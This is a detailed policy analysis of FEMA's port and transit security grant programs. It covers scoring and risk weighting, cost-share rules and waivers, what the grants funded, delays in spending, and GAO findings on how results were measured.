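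But the effectiveness score doesn't measure that share. FEMA multiplies the score of a fence around one New York terminal by the risk of the whole New York-New Jersey port area. A radio network serving every agency in the harbor gets the same multiplier, and its port-wide benefit adds only 10 percent. The score also leaves out price. The fifth round gave points for risk reduction per dollar, but GAO's account of the 2024 scoring includes no such criterion, so a $50,000 project and a $1 million project with equal scores rank equally.

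Risk affects the ranking of applications more than effectiveness does, although the formula weights the two equally, as GAO says. The two scores are multiplied, so the one that varies more in proportion has more influence, and risk scores vary widely. In fiscal 2024, the 79 port areas with risk scores of 1.26 or less could not have won an award on score even with a perfect project.

By contrast, FEMA funded projects with effectiveness scores as low as 7 in New Orleans and San Francisco. GAO does not give those port areas' risk scores, but its findings imply a rough minimum. A project with a perfect effectiveness score of 100 in a port area with a risk score of 1.26 would have scored 126 and not been funded. A project with an effectiveness score of 7 would need a port area risk score of about 18 to reach the same total, so the risk score of 20 in the example above is realistic.

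The caps did not screen out these low-scoring projects because New Orleans and San Francisco had too few recommended projects to reach their caps. In Los Angeles-Long Beach, where demand exceeded the cap, a project needed a score of at least 26 to be funded. According to FEMA's notice, the cap is meant to keep minimally effective projects in the riskiest places from being funded ahead of highly effective projects elsewhere. But it limits the total a port area can receive, so it removes weak projects only where demand exceeds the cap. A minimum effectiveness score would exclude weak projects directly. In 2021 FEMA considered adding a minimum and giving risk less weight, but did neither. It found that a minimum would spread awards to more port areas but take money from some higher-risk ones.

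A score of 7 does not necessarily mean a project is weak, because the scale rewards breadth. FEMA's current notice gives the possible ratings as 0, 1, 3 and 9, for no, minimal, moderate and significant effect. If the items within each part count equally and reviewers convert the totals to a scale of 100, a project that moderately advances one national goal and moderately reduces one local risk scores about 8. A project that completely fills the gap on one of each scores about 23, and one with a moderate effect on all nine items scores 33. The actual weights differ, but a narrow project, such as a good lock on an important gate, would probably score low under any of them. The score is therefore a poor basis for a strict cutoff unless FEMA also changes how it rewards narrow projects.

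### The bonus for national priorities

FEMA introduced the priority bonus at 10 percent in 2019 and raised it to 20 percent in 2020. Cybersecurity was the only national priority in 2020, and FEMA aimed to give it half the money. GAO found in its 2025 audit that projects with cybersecurity as their primary purpose received 12 percent of the money. From 2020 through May 2025, FEMA did not assess whether the bonus directed more money to the priorities.

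The 20 percent increase probably could not have done much. It lifts a project above others in the same port area that score up to 20 percent higher. Between port areas, it offsets only a 20 percent difference in risk, while one area's risk score may be many times another's. The increase also cannot help if few organizations apply for cybersecurity projects. To be sure that half the money went to such projects, FEMA would have had to reserve it for them and find enough eligible projects to use it.

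FEMA officials told GAO that the bonus had worked, citing a general upward trend in funding for priority projects. From 2021 through 2024, the share of funds going to projects with the bonus ranged from 16 to 42 percent. These shares are not comparable across years because FEMA changed which projects qualified. It added a second priority in 2022, which made more projects eligible. In 2023 it began to require that at least 51 percent of a project's cost serve the priority, where previously any amount had been enough.

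### What applicants can now find out

Federal rules require a funding notice to list the criteria for judging applications, their relative weights, and any other factors that may affect selection. The 2024 port notice omitted the 60/40 split, the multiplication by risk and the 5 percent set-aside. FEMA officials told GAO they had not known that notices must include all criteria and their weights. Port stakeholders in six locations said it was unclear to them how field scores led to awards. In four of those locations, they said some awards had surprised them because projects that ranked high locally did not always win.

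GAO recommended that FEMA publish the criteria and weights, publish the other selection factors, and check whether each step of the process serves the program's goals. The department agreed. According to GAO, all three were still open in March 2026, when FEMA promised to put the weights and a detailed description of the process in its next notice. FEMA planned to finish its assessment of the process by September 2026.

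FEMA only partly kept the promise in its fiscal 2026 notice, released that June. It disclosed that it may reserve up to 5 percent of the money for projects the Coast Guard recommends, that it may cap port areas, and that port areas with at least 1 percent of national maritime risk take priority over the rest. But the section on application review omits the 60/40 weights and the fact that FEMA multiplies effectiveness by risk. It also refers to four core scoring criteria but lists only three. Applicants in low-risk ports therefore can't learn from the section that even a perfect project might have no chance in the main ranking.

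Under the notice, an applicant must submit a standalone project dedicated to a national priority to earn the 20 percent bonus. A patrol boat that guards a cruise terminal among other duties does not qualify, and neither does a camera replacement that includes some cybersecurity software. Applicants therefore have a reason to split a mixed project in two, within the limit of five projects per application. The rule also conflicts with the field scoring, which favors projects that serve many goals.

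Under the 2026 notice, the 10 percent bonus goes to every project from a public agency and to private projects that the Captain of the Port certifies as having a port-wide benefit. Public bodies received 88 percent of port awards over the seven years that GAO examined. If most competing projects receive the bonus, it does little to separate them and mainly puts uncertified private projects at a disadvantage.

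### Transit awards

Because FEMA now fixes each transit agency's amount in advance, reviewers mainly check the proposed projects against the agency's security plan and the program's rules.

Scores formally counted for more in earlier years. FEMA's notices described a competitive merit review that scored transit applications, but GAO found in 2023 that FEMA had not relied on the results alone. FEMA awarded $614 million between fiscal 2015 and 2021, and it funded some applications over others that had scored higher. It also described the scoring criteria inaccurately in its fiscal 2021 notice.

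GAO's criticism concerns fairness and disclosure, and does not show that the money bought less security. A funder may have good reasons to choose a lower-scoring application, such as to avoid paying twice for similar equipment. But FEMA had not published the other factors it used, so an agency that lost to a lower-scoring applicant could not tell whether the decision was justified or reflected favoritism.

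By February 2026, FEMA had added detail about scoring and selection to its transit notices. GAO rated the two recommendations partially addressed and plans to use award data to check whether FEMA follows the published process. FEMA has also written down its reasons for the weights in the transit risk model, including the split between rail and bus, and GAO closed the related recommendation in January 2025. The model still excludes cyber threats. FEMA and its partner agencies looked for suitable data until August 2024 and concluded that no source covered every eligible transit agency.

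### Immigration enforcement and the New York award

The department chooses the national priority areas each year, so an administration can use the bonus to put its own policies into the score without changing the formula. FEMA's port notice for fiscal 2026 lists five areas: soft targets and crowded places, homeland security task forces and fusion centers (offices where agencies share intelligence), cybersecurity, election security, and "Supporting Border Crisis Response and Enforcement". FEMA's examples for the last area include taking part in the 287(g) program, which trains local officers to help enforce immigration law, and cooperating with detainers, which are Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) requests to hold a person in custody.

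A project dedicated to immigration enforcement gets the same 20 percent bonus as one dedicated to cybersecurity. If it scores 50 in the field review, the bonus raises its score to 60, ahead of a general-purpose security project in the same port that scored 59. The task-force priority also covers some immigration work, such as procedures for coordinating enforcement. A port police force that does not want to do immigration work can still earn the bonus through cybersecurity or another priority. With five priorities instead of two, more applicants can qualify, and the bonus affects the ranking less as more of them do.

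Some of FEMA's examples, such as staff to expand 287(g) screening inside correctional facilities, are hard to reconcile with the program's purpose, because the same notice excludes projects that do not primarily enhance maritime security. Such a project might qualify for the bonus and still fail the eligibility check. The notice also requires recipients to comply with executive orders on grants, but court injunctions exempt the local governments that sued in two cases, one led by Santa Clara County and the other by Chicago.

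In 2025 immigration policy affected a transit award directly rather than through an application's score. That September the department cut the award for New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the city's subways and buses, from about $33.9 million to zero. The department said it did so because New York City was a "sanctuary jurisdiction", a place that limits its cooperation with immigration enforcement. The authority is a state body and does not set the city's policy.

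New York State sued, and Judge Lewis Kaplan of the federal district court in Manhattan temporarily blocked the cut on October 1, 2025. Later that month he ruled for the state and barred the department from withholding the money because of the city's immigration policy. The law was unusually clear, because the 2007 act requires the Secretary to select transit recipients "based solely on risk", and a city's immigration policy is not a measure of the terrorism risk to its subway. The port statute requires only that the Secretary allocate funds "based on risk", so a priority bonus for immigration enforcement is probably easier to defend in the port program than the New York cut was in the transit program.

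## How much the recipient must pay

A port grant pays for only part of a project, and FEMA rejects applicants who do not commit to a cost match when they apply. In fiscal 2026, public agencies and nonprofits pay 25 percent of a project's cost. For-profit companies pay 50 percent, or 25 percent for a project with a certified port-wide benefit.

The U.S. Code caps the federal share at 75 percent and does not distinguish between public and private recipients. The 50 percent rate for companies therefore appears to be the department's own choice, and FEMA has changed it more than once.

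The match must be in cash. FEMA does not count money from other federal grants, and it does not count routine operating costs unless they create a new capability. For example, a port police force generally can't use its officers' salaries as its share of the cost of a new patrol boat.

Some projects need no match. The law exempts training for public safety personnel who enforce security zones, and FEMA waives up to $200,000 of match for the governments of American Samoa, Guam, the U.S. Virgin Islands and the Northern Mariana Islands. An award is also exempt if all its projects together cost $25,000 or less. FEMA adds up everything one entity receives in a port area, so a city can't avoid the match by having its police and fire departments apply separately.

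Because of the small-award exemption, a slightly larger project can receive less federal money. FEMA pays the full cost of a $25,000 project but only $19,500 of a public agency's $26,000 project. To receive more than $25,000 in federal money, a public agency has to propose more than $33,333 of work, and a company paying half has to propose more than $50,000.

### A $1 million camera system

A public port that budgets $1 million for a camera system pays $250,000, and FEMA pays $750,000. A private terminal that buys the same system pays $500,000, or $250,000 if it obtains the port-wide certification. FEMA's examples of projects with a port-wide benefit include shared camera systems, so a terminal could save $250,000 by giving the harbor's other agencies access to its cameras.

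FEMA does not raise the award if a project goes over budget. If the project costs less than budgeted, FEMA recalculates both the federal share and the recipient's share from the lower cost.

| Actual cost | Public port, or private terminal with certified port-wide benefit | Private terminal without certification |
|---|---|---|
| $800,000 | FEMA $600,000, recipient $200,000 | FEMA $400,000, recipient $400,000 |
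| $1,000,000 (as budgeted) | FEMA $750,000, recipient $250,000 | FEMA $500,000, recipient $500,000 |
| $1,200,000 | FEMA $750,000, recipient $450,000 | FEMA $500,000, recipient $700,000 |

With a $200,000 overrun, the public port pays 37.5 percent of the cost and the uncertified terminal 58 percent. The public port pays all of an overrun but keeps only 25 cents of each dollar it saves. It therefore has good reason to budget generously and little reason to look for savings afterward, so reviewers need to check prices before they approve the award.

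### What a match is meant to do

*Maritime Security* (Caldwell, 2010), a letter from a GAO director to a Senate committee, gave two reasons for requiring a match. A match encourages recipients to add federal money to their own spending rather than use it to replace that spending. Asking them to pay is also reasonable because they get much of the benefit. A secure port protects a terminal's profits and a region's trade.

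A match also lets the same federal budget support more project spending. If every recipient pays 25 percent, the $95 million planned for fiscal 2026 supports about $127 million of projects. At 50 percent, it would support $190 million.

Finally, a match screens out projects that applicants do not value. If FEMA paid the full cost, a port might accept a $1 million system it valued at only $100,000, but it would probably decline if it had to contribute $250,000. One local grant manager told GAO that she generally supported the match because it ensured that the people involved had a stake in the project.

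The cost share tests what a project is worth to the applicant, but the grants exist partly to protect others. Suppose the camera system costs $1 million and is worth $300,000 to the terminal that buys it and another $900,000 to the rest of the harbor. The project is worth its cost, but the terminal will refuse to pay a 50 percent share, which is $500,000. It will accept a 25 percent share, which is $250,000. This is the best argument for the port-wide discount, though it depends on the Captain of the Port judging correctly which projects help the wider harbor.

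A match can also exclude applicants that value a project but have little cash. Professional Mariner reported that a member of a maritime security advisory committee said many port executives believed "we can't afford grants". The member blamed the match and the cost of maintaining the equipment afterward.

Caldwell mentioned the option of a sliding scale, which would base the match on the applicant's fiscal capacity. FEMA's rates depend mainly on whether the recipient is public or private, which is a crude guide to what it can afford. A large port authority may have far more money than a small private terminal but pay half the terminal's rate.

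Transit agencies pay no match. FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2026 Transit Security Grant Program (TSGP)* (2026), the program's listing on the federal grants site, says that the program requires no cost sharing but does not explain why. Transit agencies are public and have no private owners to profit from the grant, which might justify the exemption, but it would equally justify exempting public ports, which pay 25 percent. Caldwell's argument about local benefits also applies to transit, because a safer subway benefits its own city most.

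### The years without a match

The port match has changed repeatedly, and Congress suspended it for three rounds during and after the financial crisis.

| Fiscal year | Public recipients | Private recipients | Form of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2008 | 25% | 50% | Cash |
| 2009, regular round | 25% | 50% | Cash or in-kind |
| 2009 stimulus round, 2010 and 2011 | None | None | None |
| 2012 | 25% | 50% | Cash or in-kind, but cash for construction |
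| 2017 | 25% | 25% | Not specified |
| 2018 | 25% | 50%, with an exception for port-wide benefit | Cash or in-kind |
| 2026 | 25% | 50%, or 25% with port-wide benefit | Cash |

An in-kind match consists of donated goods or services. FEMA's *PSGP Program Guidance* (2012) gives the example of a vendor that sells a port a mobile command center and donates the communications equipment for it. The port could count the value of the donated equipment toward its share. The 2012 rules also let recipients pay their share over the 24 months of the award rather than all at the start.

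*PSGP 2017 Overview and Highlights* (Davis, 2017), a FEMA presentation, announced a flat cost-share rate for public and private entities for 2017. A year later, FEMA's *Port Security Grant Program (PSGP)* slides listed the 50 percent rate for private entities as a key change.

The three rounds without a match distributed about $673 million. While those rounds were open, applicants could still request money from earlier rounds, but only if they paid a match. Earlier money was still available because FEMA then gave each of the highest-risk port areas a fixed sum, which a local "fiduciary agent" managed while the port area chose its projects. An applicant could often choose which year's money to request.

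Many applicants preferred grants that required no match. By September 2011, the highest-risk port areas had not assigned $109.7 million of their $504.6 million from the years that required a match to any project, or about 22 percent. For fiscal 2010, when no match applied, the figure was $6.1 million of $173.1 million, or 3.5 percent. One port area received proposals worth twice its 2011 allocation and had to turn projects away, while more than $9 million of its 2008 and 2009 money was still unused.

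Fiduciary agents in eight of the 11 port areas GAO studied reported weaker demand in years when the grants required a match. They said some applicants could not afford the match during the recession. Others struggled to keep their share in the budget while they waited for FEMA to release the grant. Some facility owners already met the Coast Guard's requirements and did not want to spend their own money on anything more. One agent had to ask for proposals three times to use up her port area's 2008 grant money.

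The match probably reduced demand, but the gap between 22 and 3.5 percent overstates its effect. FEMA introduced deadlines for submitting projects in fiscal 2010, the same year that the regular round stopped requiring a match, and the deadlines alone would have left less money unassigned. Late approval of port-wide plans had also delayed the earlier rounds. Some applicants who avoided the 2008 and 2009 money might have paid the match if they had not expected better terms the next year. Several fiduciary agents said that applicants delayed projects until they knew whether the next round would require a match.

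Later demand suggests that a predictable match doesn't leave a program short of applicants. In 2017, when the match was a flat 25 percent, FEMA reviewed projects worth $543 million for $100 million in grants. In 2024, with a match still in force, it had more qualified projects than it could fund. These figures don't count any cash-poor ports that never applied.

### Waivers for hardship

The law lets the Secretary approve a lower match, or none, for a worthwhile project that cannot go ahead otherwise. In 2010 Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey complained to GAO that the match was blocking security projects at the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, and that the waiver process was long and rarely successful.

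An appendix to GAO's 2011 audit lists 22 steps for reviewing a port's request to waive its cost share. The request went through the leadership of FEMA's grants office, then to FEMA's Administrator and finally to the Secretary of Homeland Security. FEMA had told ports to expect a decision in about 30 days, but approvals took an average of 126 days after FEMA had all the paperwork, with a range of 55 to 268 days.

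The department approved waivers more often than the senator suggested. Of 31 requests that ports submitted after July 2009, it had approved 22 and denied one by the time of the audit. Ports had withdrawn two, and six were pending. These figures don't include ports that the process discouraged from requesting a waiver. One fiduciary agent said her port's reviewers would be unlikely to recommend a project that depended on one.

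Much of the delay seems to have served little purpose. Requests took an average of 74 days to be approved by the grants office and another 52 days to pass through the remaining 11 steps. No one in those later steps overturned an approval, and the only denial came from the grants office. The department defended the higher-level reviews as due diligence.

GAO recommended that FEMA find the sources of delay and speed up the process. In March 2012 the Secretary let FEMA's Administrator approve waivers, which removed six of the 22 steps. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented but did not report how long requests took afterward. If the six steps had taken a proportionate share of the last 52 days, removing them would have saved about 28 days, and the average would still have been more than three times what FEMA had promised.

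A waiver doesn't increase the federal award. *Update to Port Security Grant Program (PSGP) Cost-Share Waiver Process* (Harman, 2012), a FEMA bulletin that the 2026 notice still cites, gives the example of a port that plans to buy a 27-foot boat for $100,000, with $75,000 from FEMA and $25,000 of its own. If FEMA waives the match, the port buys a 25-foot boat for $75,000 instead. For the $1 million camera system, a waiver would leave the public port with $750,000 to spend and the uncertified terminal with $500,000.

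The recipient must therefore show that the smaller project can still meet its original objectives. It must also submit a revised budget, explain the economic problem that prevents it from paying, and certify that it will still comply with security rules. The Captain of the Port has to review the project again and sign the request.

Under the stricter 2026 rules, FEMA will consider a waiver only after the award, and only if the recipient can show new and significant financial hardship. A port that loses revenue halfway through a project may qualify, but one that was already too poor to pay when it applied does not. The waiver therefore offers little help to the applicants a match is most likely to deter.

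### Whether the match changed what recipients spent

Even a recipient that pays its match in full may use the grant to replace its own spending. Suppose a private terminal has set aside $1 million for cameras, then wins a grant for half the cost. It spends $500,000 of its own money on the cameras and moves the other $500,000 to dredging. The terminal has met the 50 percent match, but the harbor is no more secure than it would have been without the grant. The match does limit this substitution, because a grant for the full cost would have freed the whole $1 million.

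A maintenance-of-effort rule addresses the problem more directly by requiring recipients to keep up their existing spending. The terminal would have to spend the $500,000 it saved on other security work. The fiscal 2026 port notice lists maintenance of effort as "Not Applicable", so a recipient can cut its other security spending without breaking such a rule. To enforce one, FEMA would need to know each recipient's normal security budget and allow for unusual years.

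Early in the program, GAO's *Risk Management* (2005) warned that if a grant does not encourage recipients to contribute, they may rely on federal money and spend their own on other things. GAO recommended that the department clarify in its grant guidance when getting more from each federal dollar, or "leveraging", should be a strategic goal.

GAO later closed the recommendation as implemented, citing the 2008 guidance, which set the match at 25 and 50 percent and stated the aim of leveraging federal resources as far as possible. But the same rates had applied in fiscal 2006 and 2007, so the 2008 guidance did not raise the share recipients had to pay. GAO's explanation includes no figures on recipients' spending. Congress suspended the match the following year.

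The 2011 audit measured how much federal money ports had left unassigned, which is weak evidence of the size of their own security budgets. Neither that audit nor GAO's follow-up tested whether the match led recipients to spend more on security than they would have otherwise.

The 2018 change offers a way to test it, because FEMA doubled the standard rate for private companies and left the public rate at 25 percent. A researcher could compare how private and public recipients' total security spending changed after 2018, leaving out private projects that qualified for the port-wide exception. The comparison would need security budgets from several years before and after the change, including those of companies that stopped applying when the rate rose.

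## What the money bought and how fast it was spent

FEMA awarded $390 million in port grants from fiscal 2021 through 2024. According to GAO's 2025 audit, 59 percent of that money went to response vessels, surveillance cameras and cybersecurity.

| Port project type | Amount | Projects | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response vessels | $88.2 million | 306 | $288,000 |
| Surveillance cameras | $76.1 million | 321 | $237,000 |
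| Cybersecurity | $64.0 million | 197 | $325,000 |
| All other types | $161.7 million | 714 | $226,000 |

The last row includes radios, fences, training, exercises, staff costs and drones. The average for vessels is low partly because the category covers new motors and electronics for boats that ports already own, as well as new boats.

Some of the cybersecurity money went to ship-to-shore cranes, which move containers between ships and the dock. By June 2024, American ports were using an estimated 209 cranes made by one Chinese company. Since 2023, federal agencies have warned of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking threat to critical infrastructure. FEMA funded 11 crane projects in fiscal 2023 and 2024. GAO found no mention of cranes in the cybersecurity projects from the previous two years. When Coast Guard specialists examined Chinese-made cranes at seven seaports in 2024,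 they found weak passwords, outdated software and poorly separated networks, but no active intrusion. Other industrial control systems have similar weaknesses, some of which, such as weak passwords, are cheap to fix.

Other grants bought a fire boat, bridge cameras to monitor the waterway below, and a radio system that lets several agencies talk to one another. Port officials in four places said that a vessel belonging to one agency also helped neighbors that had too few boats.

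Because the scoring favors high-risk ports, eight of the 131 port areas received 56 percent of the $690 million awarded from fiscal 2018 through 2024. New York-New Jersey alone received $128.7 million. Escanaba, on Lake Michigan, received $2,995 over the same seven years, and about 50 port areas received nothing.

Some recipients could have paid for the work themselves. In the 2005 round, a Fortune 500 company received almost $1 million for fences and surveillance at a refinery, and contributed an equal amount. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General, the company had recently reported a quarterly profit of more than $1.2 billion. The department had let Fortune 500 companies back in after the previous round excluded them. The auditors recommended that private applicants show how a grant would add to their own security spending. The department replied that it would ask all applicants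 to describe the effect of doing or not doing the project. The auditors considered the matter unresolved because the department did not explain whether companies would face closer scrutiny.

### What transit agencies bought

Transit agencies spent more of their money on people. GAO's 2023 audit covers 437 projects from fiscal 2015 through 2021, worth $614 million.

| Transit project type | Amount | Share |
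|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement | $245.2 million | 40% |
| Equipment | $211.5 million | 34% |
| Infrastructure | $55.7 million | 9% |
| Training and exercises | $45.8 million | 7% |
| Public awareness campaigns | $34.6 million | 6% |
| Planning | $21.1 million | 3% |

More than half of the law enforcement money, $139.4 million, kept existing specialized teams running. These teams include anti-terrorism patrols, mobile screening teams with bomb technicians, and dogs and handlers that search for explosives. Another $65 million paid for overtime and extra patrols, for example at big sporting events, and $40.8 million created new teams.

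The largest share of the equipment money went to cameras and video systems. GAO's text gives the amount as $8.3 million, which must be a misprint, because subtracting the other equipment items from the total leaves about $83.3 million. Cybersecurity received $39.3 million, detectors for intruders, explosives and other threats $18 million, and fences and access controls $16.7 million. Another $42.5 million went to projects that the auditors could not assign to a single category. Some were described only in terms as vague as "facility hardening", so about a fifth of the equipment money is hard to trace to particular purchases.

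FEMA made only 21 infrastructure grants, averaging about $2.7 million. Officials at 11 of the 23 agencies that GAO interviewed said they avoided proposing projects that would use up a large part of the program's budget. Eighteen of the 23 had other sources of money for security, such as Federal Transit Administration grants. The purchases therefore reflect what fits within this grant as well as what agencies need, and an agency might apply for a dog team even if it considers a tunnel barrier its most urgent project.

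As with ports, a few recipients received most of the money. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority received $166.9 million, and the top five agencies together received 69 percent of the total.

### How slowly recipients spent it

For much of the programs' first decade, most of the money sat unspent for years. Auditors took three snapshots.

| Date of snapshot | Grants covered | Awarded | Spent | Share spent |
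|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2004 | Port awards, June 2002 to December 2003 | $515 million | $107 million | 21% |
| February 2009 | Transit, fiscal 2006 to 2008 | $755 million | $21 million | 3% |
| September 2011 | Port, fiscal 2006 to 2010 | $1,676 million | $395 million | 24% |

The shares are not directly comparable because the grants were of different ages. Nearly half of the transit money in the 2009 snapshot was from fiscal 2008, and recipients had had little time to spend it. But age does not explain the slow spending of the fiscal 2006 grants. Recipients had spent less than 6 percent of that money by February 2009, a month before the original deadline for finishing the work, according to figures in GAO's 2009 audit.

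The unspent balance from the first three rounds of port grants fell from $347.4 million to $179.5 million between the two reviews by the DHS Office of Inspector General. But 52 projects from the second and third rounds, worth $49.5 million, had not drawn any of their money by the second review, about two years after the third round. The auditors found that many recipients had not been ready to use their grants and that the department had too few staff to follow their progress.

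Spending figures also understate how much work is under way. FEMA reimburses recipients after they incur a cost, and a port may not pay its contractor until the job is done, so a fence could be three-quarters built with no spending recorded. Some ports then wait for a local government to approve the claim, or submit claims only a few times a year. In January 2011 FEMA asked recipients to submit claims at least every quarter. GAO found in 2011 that claims rose at first for some grant years, then leveled off.

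A better measure of delay is the money that recipients were not yet allowed to use, which was $407.8 million (24 percent) of the port grants in September 2011 and about $421 million (56 percent) of the transit grants in February 2009. Slow billing cannot explain these sums because the recipients did not yet have permission to start work.

### Where the time went

Much of the delay arose because the department awarded money to high-risk transit regions before they had negotiated their projects with TSA. For fiscal 2006 grants, project approval took an average of 9.7 months. This process was meant to let TSA and the agencies adapt projects as circumstances changed, but it used up time that the agencies needed for the work. Some agencies also needed approval from a board or a state legislature, which might not be in session. When Congress removed the transit program's cost share for fiscal 2008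 and 2009, some agencies had to revise their projects and budgets again.

In the port program, a new planning rule had a similar effect. In August 2007, as it shifted toward shared projects, FEMA told the higher-risk port areas to write a port-wide risk mitigation plan before proposing such projects. Final plans were due by May 2008, but only three of the 11 port areas that GAO studied met that date. FEMA did not enforce its timetable, which a senior official called unreasonably aggressive for some ports. The panel that approved the plans met only every two months. The Columbia-Snake River port area got its approval in September 2009. By then FEMA had announced four rounds of grants, and the area had been unable to submit a project for any of them. Differences in the cost match then led applicants to favor the newer rounds, which left older money unused.

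After a project was approved, FEMA still had to review its budget and its effects on the environment and historic sites. Federal law requires agencies to consider a project's environmental effects, and reasonable alternatives, before going ahead. When FEMA took over the transit grants in April 2007, it found that the department had never fully built environmental review into the program and that few staff knew how to run it. Applicants were slow to supply the information. FEMA's own environmental rules dated from 1996 and dealt with disasters. In March 2009, 72 transit projects worth $88 million were still under review, a third of them from fiscal 2006.

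Until fiscal 2009, transit agencies applied for and received grants through their state governments, and FEMA sent its notices to the states. For fiscal 2006 grants, one notice allowed an agency to "obligate and expend" funds, which meant that it could start work but needed another notice before it could collect any money. Transit officials found this confusing, and some did not know when they could begin.

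The split between TSA and FEMA made it harder to tell where a project was stuck. TSA approved projects and FEMA released the money, but FEMA had no system to track a project through its reviews. GAO found that FEMA's analysts kept a spreadsheet that TSA could not see, and that the amounts it showed on hold did not match those in FEMA's financial system. Two years later the port analysts were still keeping separate spreadsheets, and another system the department used had lost some application information.

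Because of these delays, one transit agency that won $4 million in fiscal 2006 for a security response center had less than ten of its 30 months left to build it. The agency did not receive permission to start until June 11, 2008, and asked for an extension to June 2010. Its wait was typical of high-risk regions, where the average that year was 20.3 months. FEMA eventually gave a one-year extension to all fiscal 2006 transit grants that were due to expire in March 2009.

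In both programs, the places that the department considered most at risk were slower to use their grants. In the main fiscal 2007 transit round, high-risk regions took an average of 9.2 months to start work, compared with 1.8 months for lower-risk agencies. In the port program, the two higher-risk groups had drawn 17 and 21 percent of their money by September 2011, while the lower-risk groups had drawn more than half. All recipients had to pass FEMA's reviews, but high-risk places received a sum first and chose projects later, while lower-risk places competed for grants by proposing specific projects. This difference probably explains much of the gap. Project size may explain some of it, since a large system in a busy harbor takes longer to design and review.

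### What FEMA changed

FEMA first changed the order of decisions. From fiscal 2009 transit agencies applied directly, without going through their states, and DHS had to settle each agency's amount when it announced the awards. In fiscal 2010 the higher-risk port areas had 45 days after their initial application to name their projects, and in 2011 they had to name them in the application. Now that FEMA ranks individual projects, every port award is tied to a project from the start, so money should no longer build up unassigned as it did before 2011.

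FEMA also simplified the notices, moving to a single memo that released the funds, and sorted port projects by their likely environmental effect. Under a July 2010 assessment, classroom training, planning and portable equipment count as having no impact, so FEMA can shorten or skip their review. Construction still needs a closer look. In 2011 FEMA began to require the environmental paperwork along with the project proposal, and set target times:

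| Type of review | Target time |
|---|---|
| Initial review | 15 to 25 days |
| Regional review that finds no harm | 2 to 3 months |
| Regional review that finds harm | 3 to 12 months |

Under this system, a patrol boat should pass review quickly, but a new perimeter wall could still be delayed by a year. Local grant managers in five of 11 port areas told GAO that the reviews had improved. GAO could not confirm this because too many dates were missing from FEMA's records.

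TSA and FEMA took longer to settle their division of labor. The agreement that now defines their roles dates from 2020, eleven years after GAO criticized the lack of one. Congress also gave recipients more time to use their grants. Since fiscal 2022, transit agencies have had 48 months for infrastructure projects and 36 months for everything else. The longer periods make projects less likely to run out of time but don't speed up spending.

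The evidence that grants now move faster is mainly these changes in procedure rather than recent spending rates. Fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025, and recipients of that year's port grants still have until August 2029, almost four years later, to finish spending the money. This delay matters most for threats that change quickly, such as cyberattacks, because a port may install software to meet a risk it described in its application three years earlier.

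### Paying to keep things working

Equipment often has to last much longer than the grant that bought it. In one port, a grant-funded fire boat is nearing the end of its useful life after about 15 years in a saltwater ship channel. Local officials told GAO that replacing it with another grant would be nearly impossible because boats now cost more and the program has less money to award. Software and servers age faster, and officials in one place said replacing them every few years can be cheaper than paying a contractor to keep an old system running.

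From fiscal 2021 through 2024, about 9 percent of port grant money, or roughly $35 million, went to maintaining what ports already had. That share may be reasonable if owners pay for the rest of the upkeep, but officials reported difficulty getting grants to replace worn-out equipment. The scoring may be part of the reason, because reviewers rate how much a project reduces a port's weaknesses, and a replacement camera may seem to add little if the old one still works.

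The need for replacement grows with every purchase. If a program buys $10 million of cameras every year and each camera lasts ten years, every purchase in the first ten years adds to the number of cameras in use. From the eleventh year on, $10 million of cameras wear out each year, and replacing them takes the whole budget, leaving nothing for new sites. The port program is in a harder position because its budget has shrunk. According to GAO's 2011 audit, it provided almost $2.5 billion from fiscal 2002 through 2011, or nearly $250 million a year. From 2018 through 2024 it awarded a little under $100 million a year, from which it would have to replace boats and cameras bought when it had more money.

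Transit agencies face upkeep costs sooner because they spend so much of the money on staff. From fiscal 2015 through 2021, $139.4 million, or 23 percent of all transit awards, sustained existing police teams. A camera may keep recording for years after its grant ends, but an agency must pay a dog team's handler every year. If an award shrinks, the agency must find that money elsewhere or disband the team.

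## Whether anyone measured the results

Auditors have pressed the Department of Homeland Security since 2005 for information on how much the projects it funds help, and it still has little. A funder needs that information to decide, for example, whether to replace a port's old cameras.

### Early requests for measures

In 2005 GAO examined how three parts of the department managed risk, including the Office for Domestic Preparedness, which then ran the port grants. Congress and the administration had set broad goals for the grants, but without measurable objectives nobody could tell how far the grants had closed gaps in security. GAO recommended that the office write such objectives, use them to gauge progress and adjust the program to match.

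GAO later closed this recommendation as implemented, citing the 2008 grant guidance. Under that guidance, most of the money went to the riskiest ports, and officials ranked each port's proposals by how much risk they would reduce and how cost-effective they were. These rankings relied on predictions of what each project would do, and GAO cited no check in its explanation of whether those predictions came true.

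The Coast Guard had something closer to a measure of results for its own port security work. It estimated the percentage by which its program reduced terrorism risk each year, then divided that by the program's cost in billions of dollars, so a program that cut risk by 2 percent for $100 million would score 20 percent per billion. The accuracy of this figure depends on the risk estimates, but it lets managers compare uses of money. GAO's explanation includes no equivalent figure for the grants.

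The DHS Office of Inspector General raised the same concern in 2006. According to GAO's 2011 audit, the inspectors credited the port grants with improving general preparedness but doubted that the department knew how much the grants had reduced risk.

The transit program had the same gap. In a 2009 audit based on program documents and interviews with department and transit officials, GAO found that FEMA had begun work on measures for its grants in general, but that FEMA and TSA had no plan or milestones for measures specific to transit. GAO concluded that the department could not measure the effectiveness of the program or its investments, and recommended that the two agencies write a plan together.

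In response to GAO's recommendation, FEMA and TSA said they would track how many training gaps closed, using TSA's Baseline Assessment for Security Enhancement, which rates a transit agency's training program green, yellow or red. GAO closed the recommendation on that basis. A rating by TSA is better evidence than a count of courses, because an agency can hold many courses and still train its staff badly. But training and exercises together received only 7 percent of transit awards from fiscal 2015 through 2021, and an agency might improve its rating with its own money.

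TSA also tracked hardening at stations, tunnels and other assets it considered nationally critical. It checked whether anyone had fixed the weaknesses it had identified, or had at least funded a fix. The 2012 risk model rated each asset from 1 to 3 by how much of the work was complete. This comes close to an outcome measure, although finishing a fix doesn't prove that it works.

GAO had also recommended that FEMA monitor projects after completion, possibly with help from TSA's inspectors, to check that they met the program's security requirements. In fiscal 2013, FEMA redesigned its monitoring so that analysts screened every open award, scored it for risk, and reserved closer reviews and site visits for those with high scores. GAO closed this recommendation too, but its explanation does not mention TSA's inspectors. The screening identifies awards with administrative problems, so a port or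 transit agency whose paperwork is in order could put its cameras in the wrong place and not receive a site visit.

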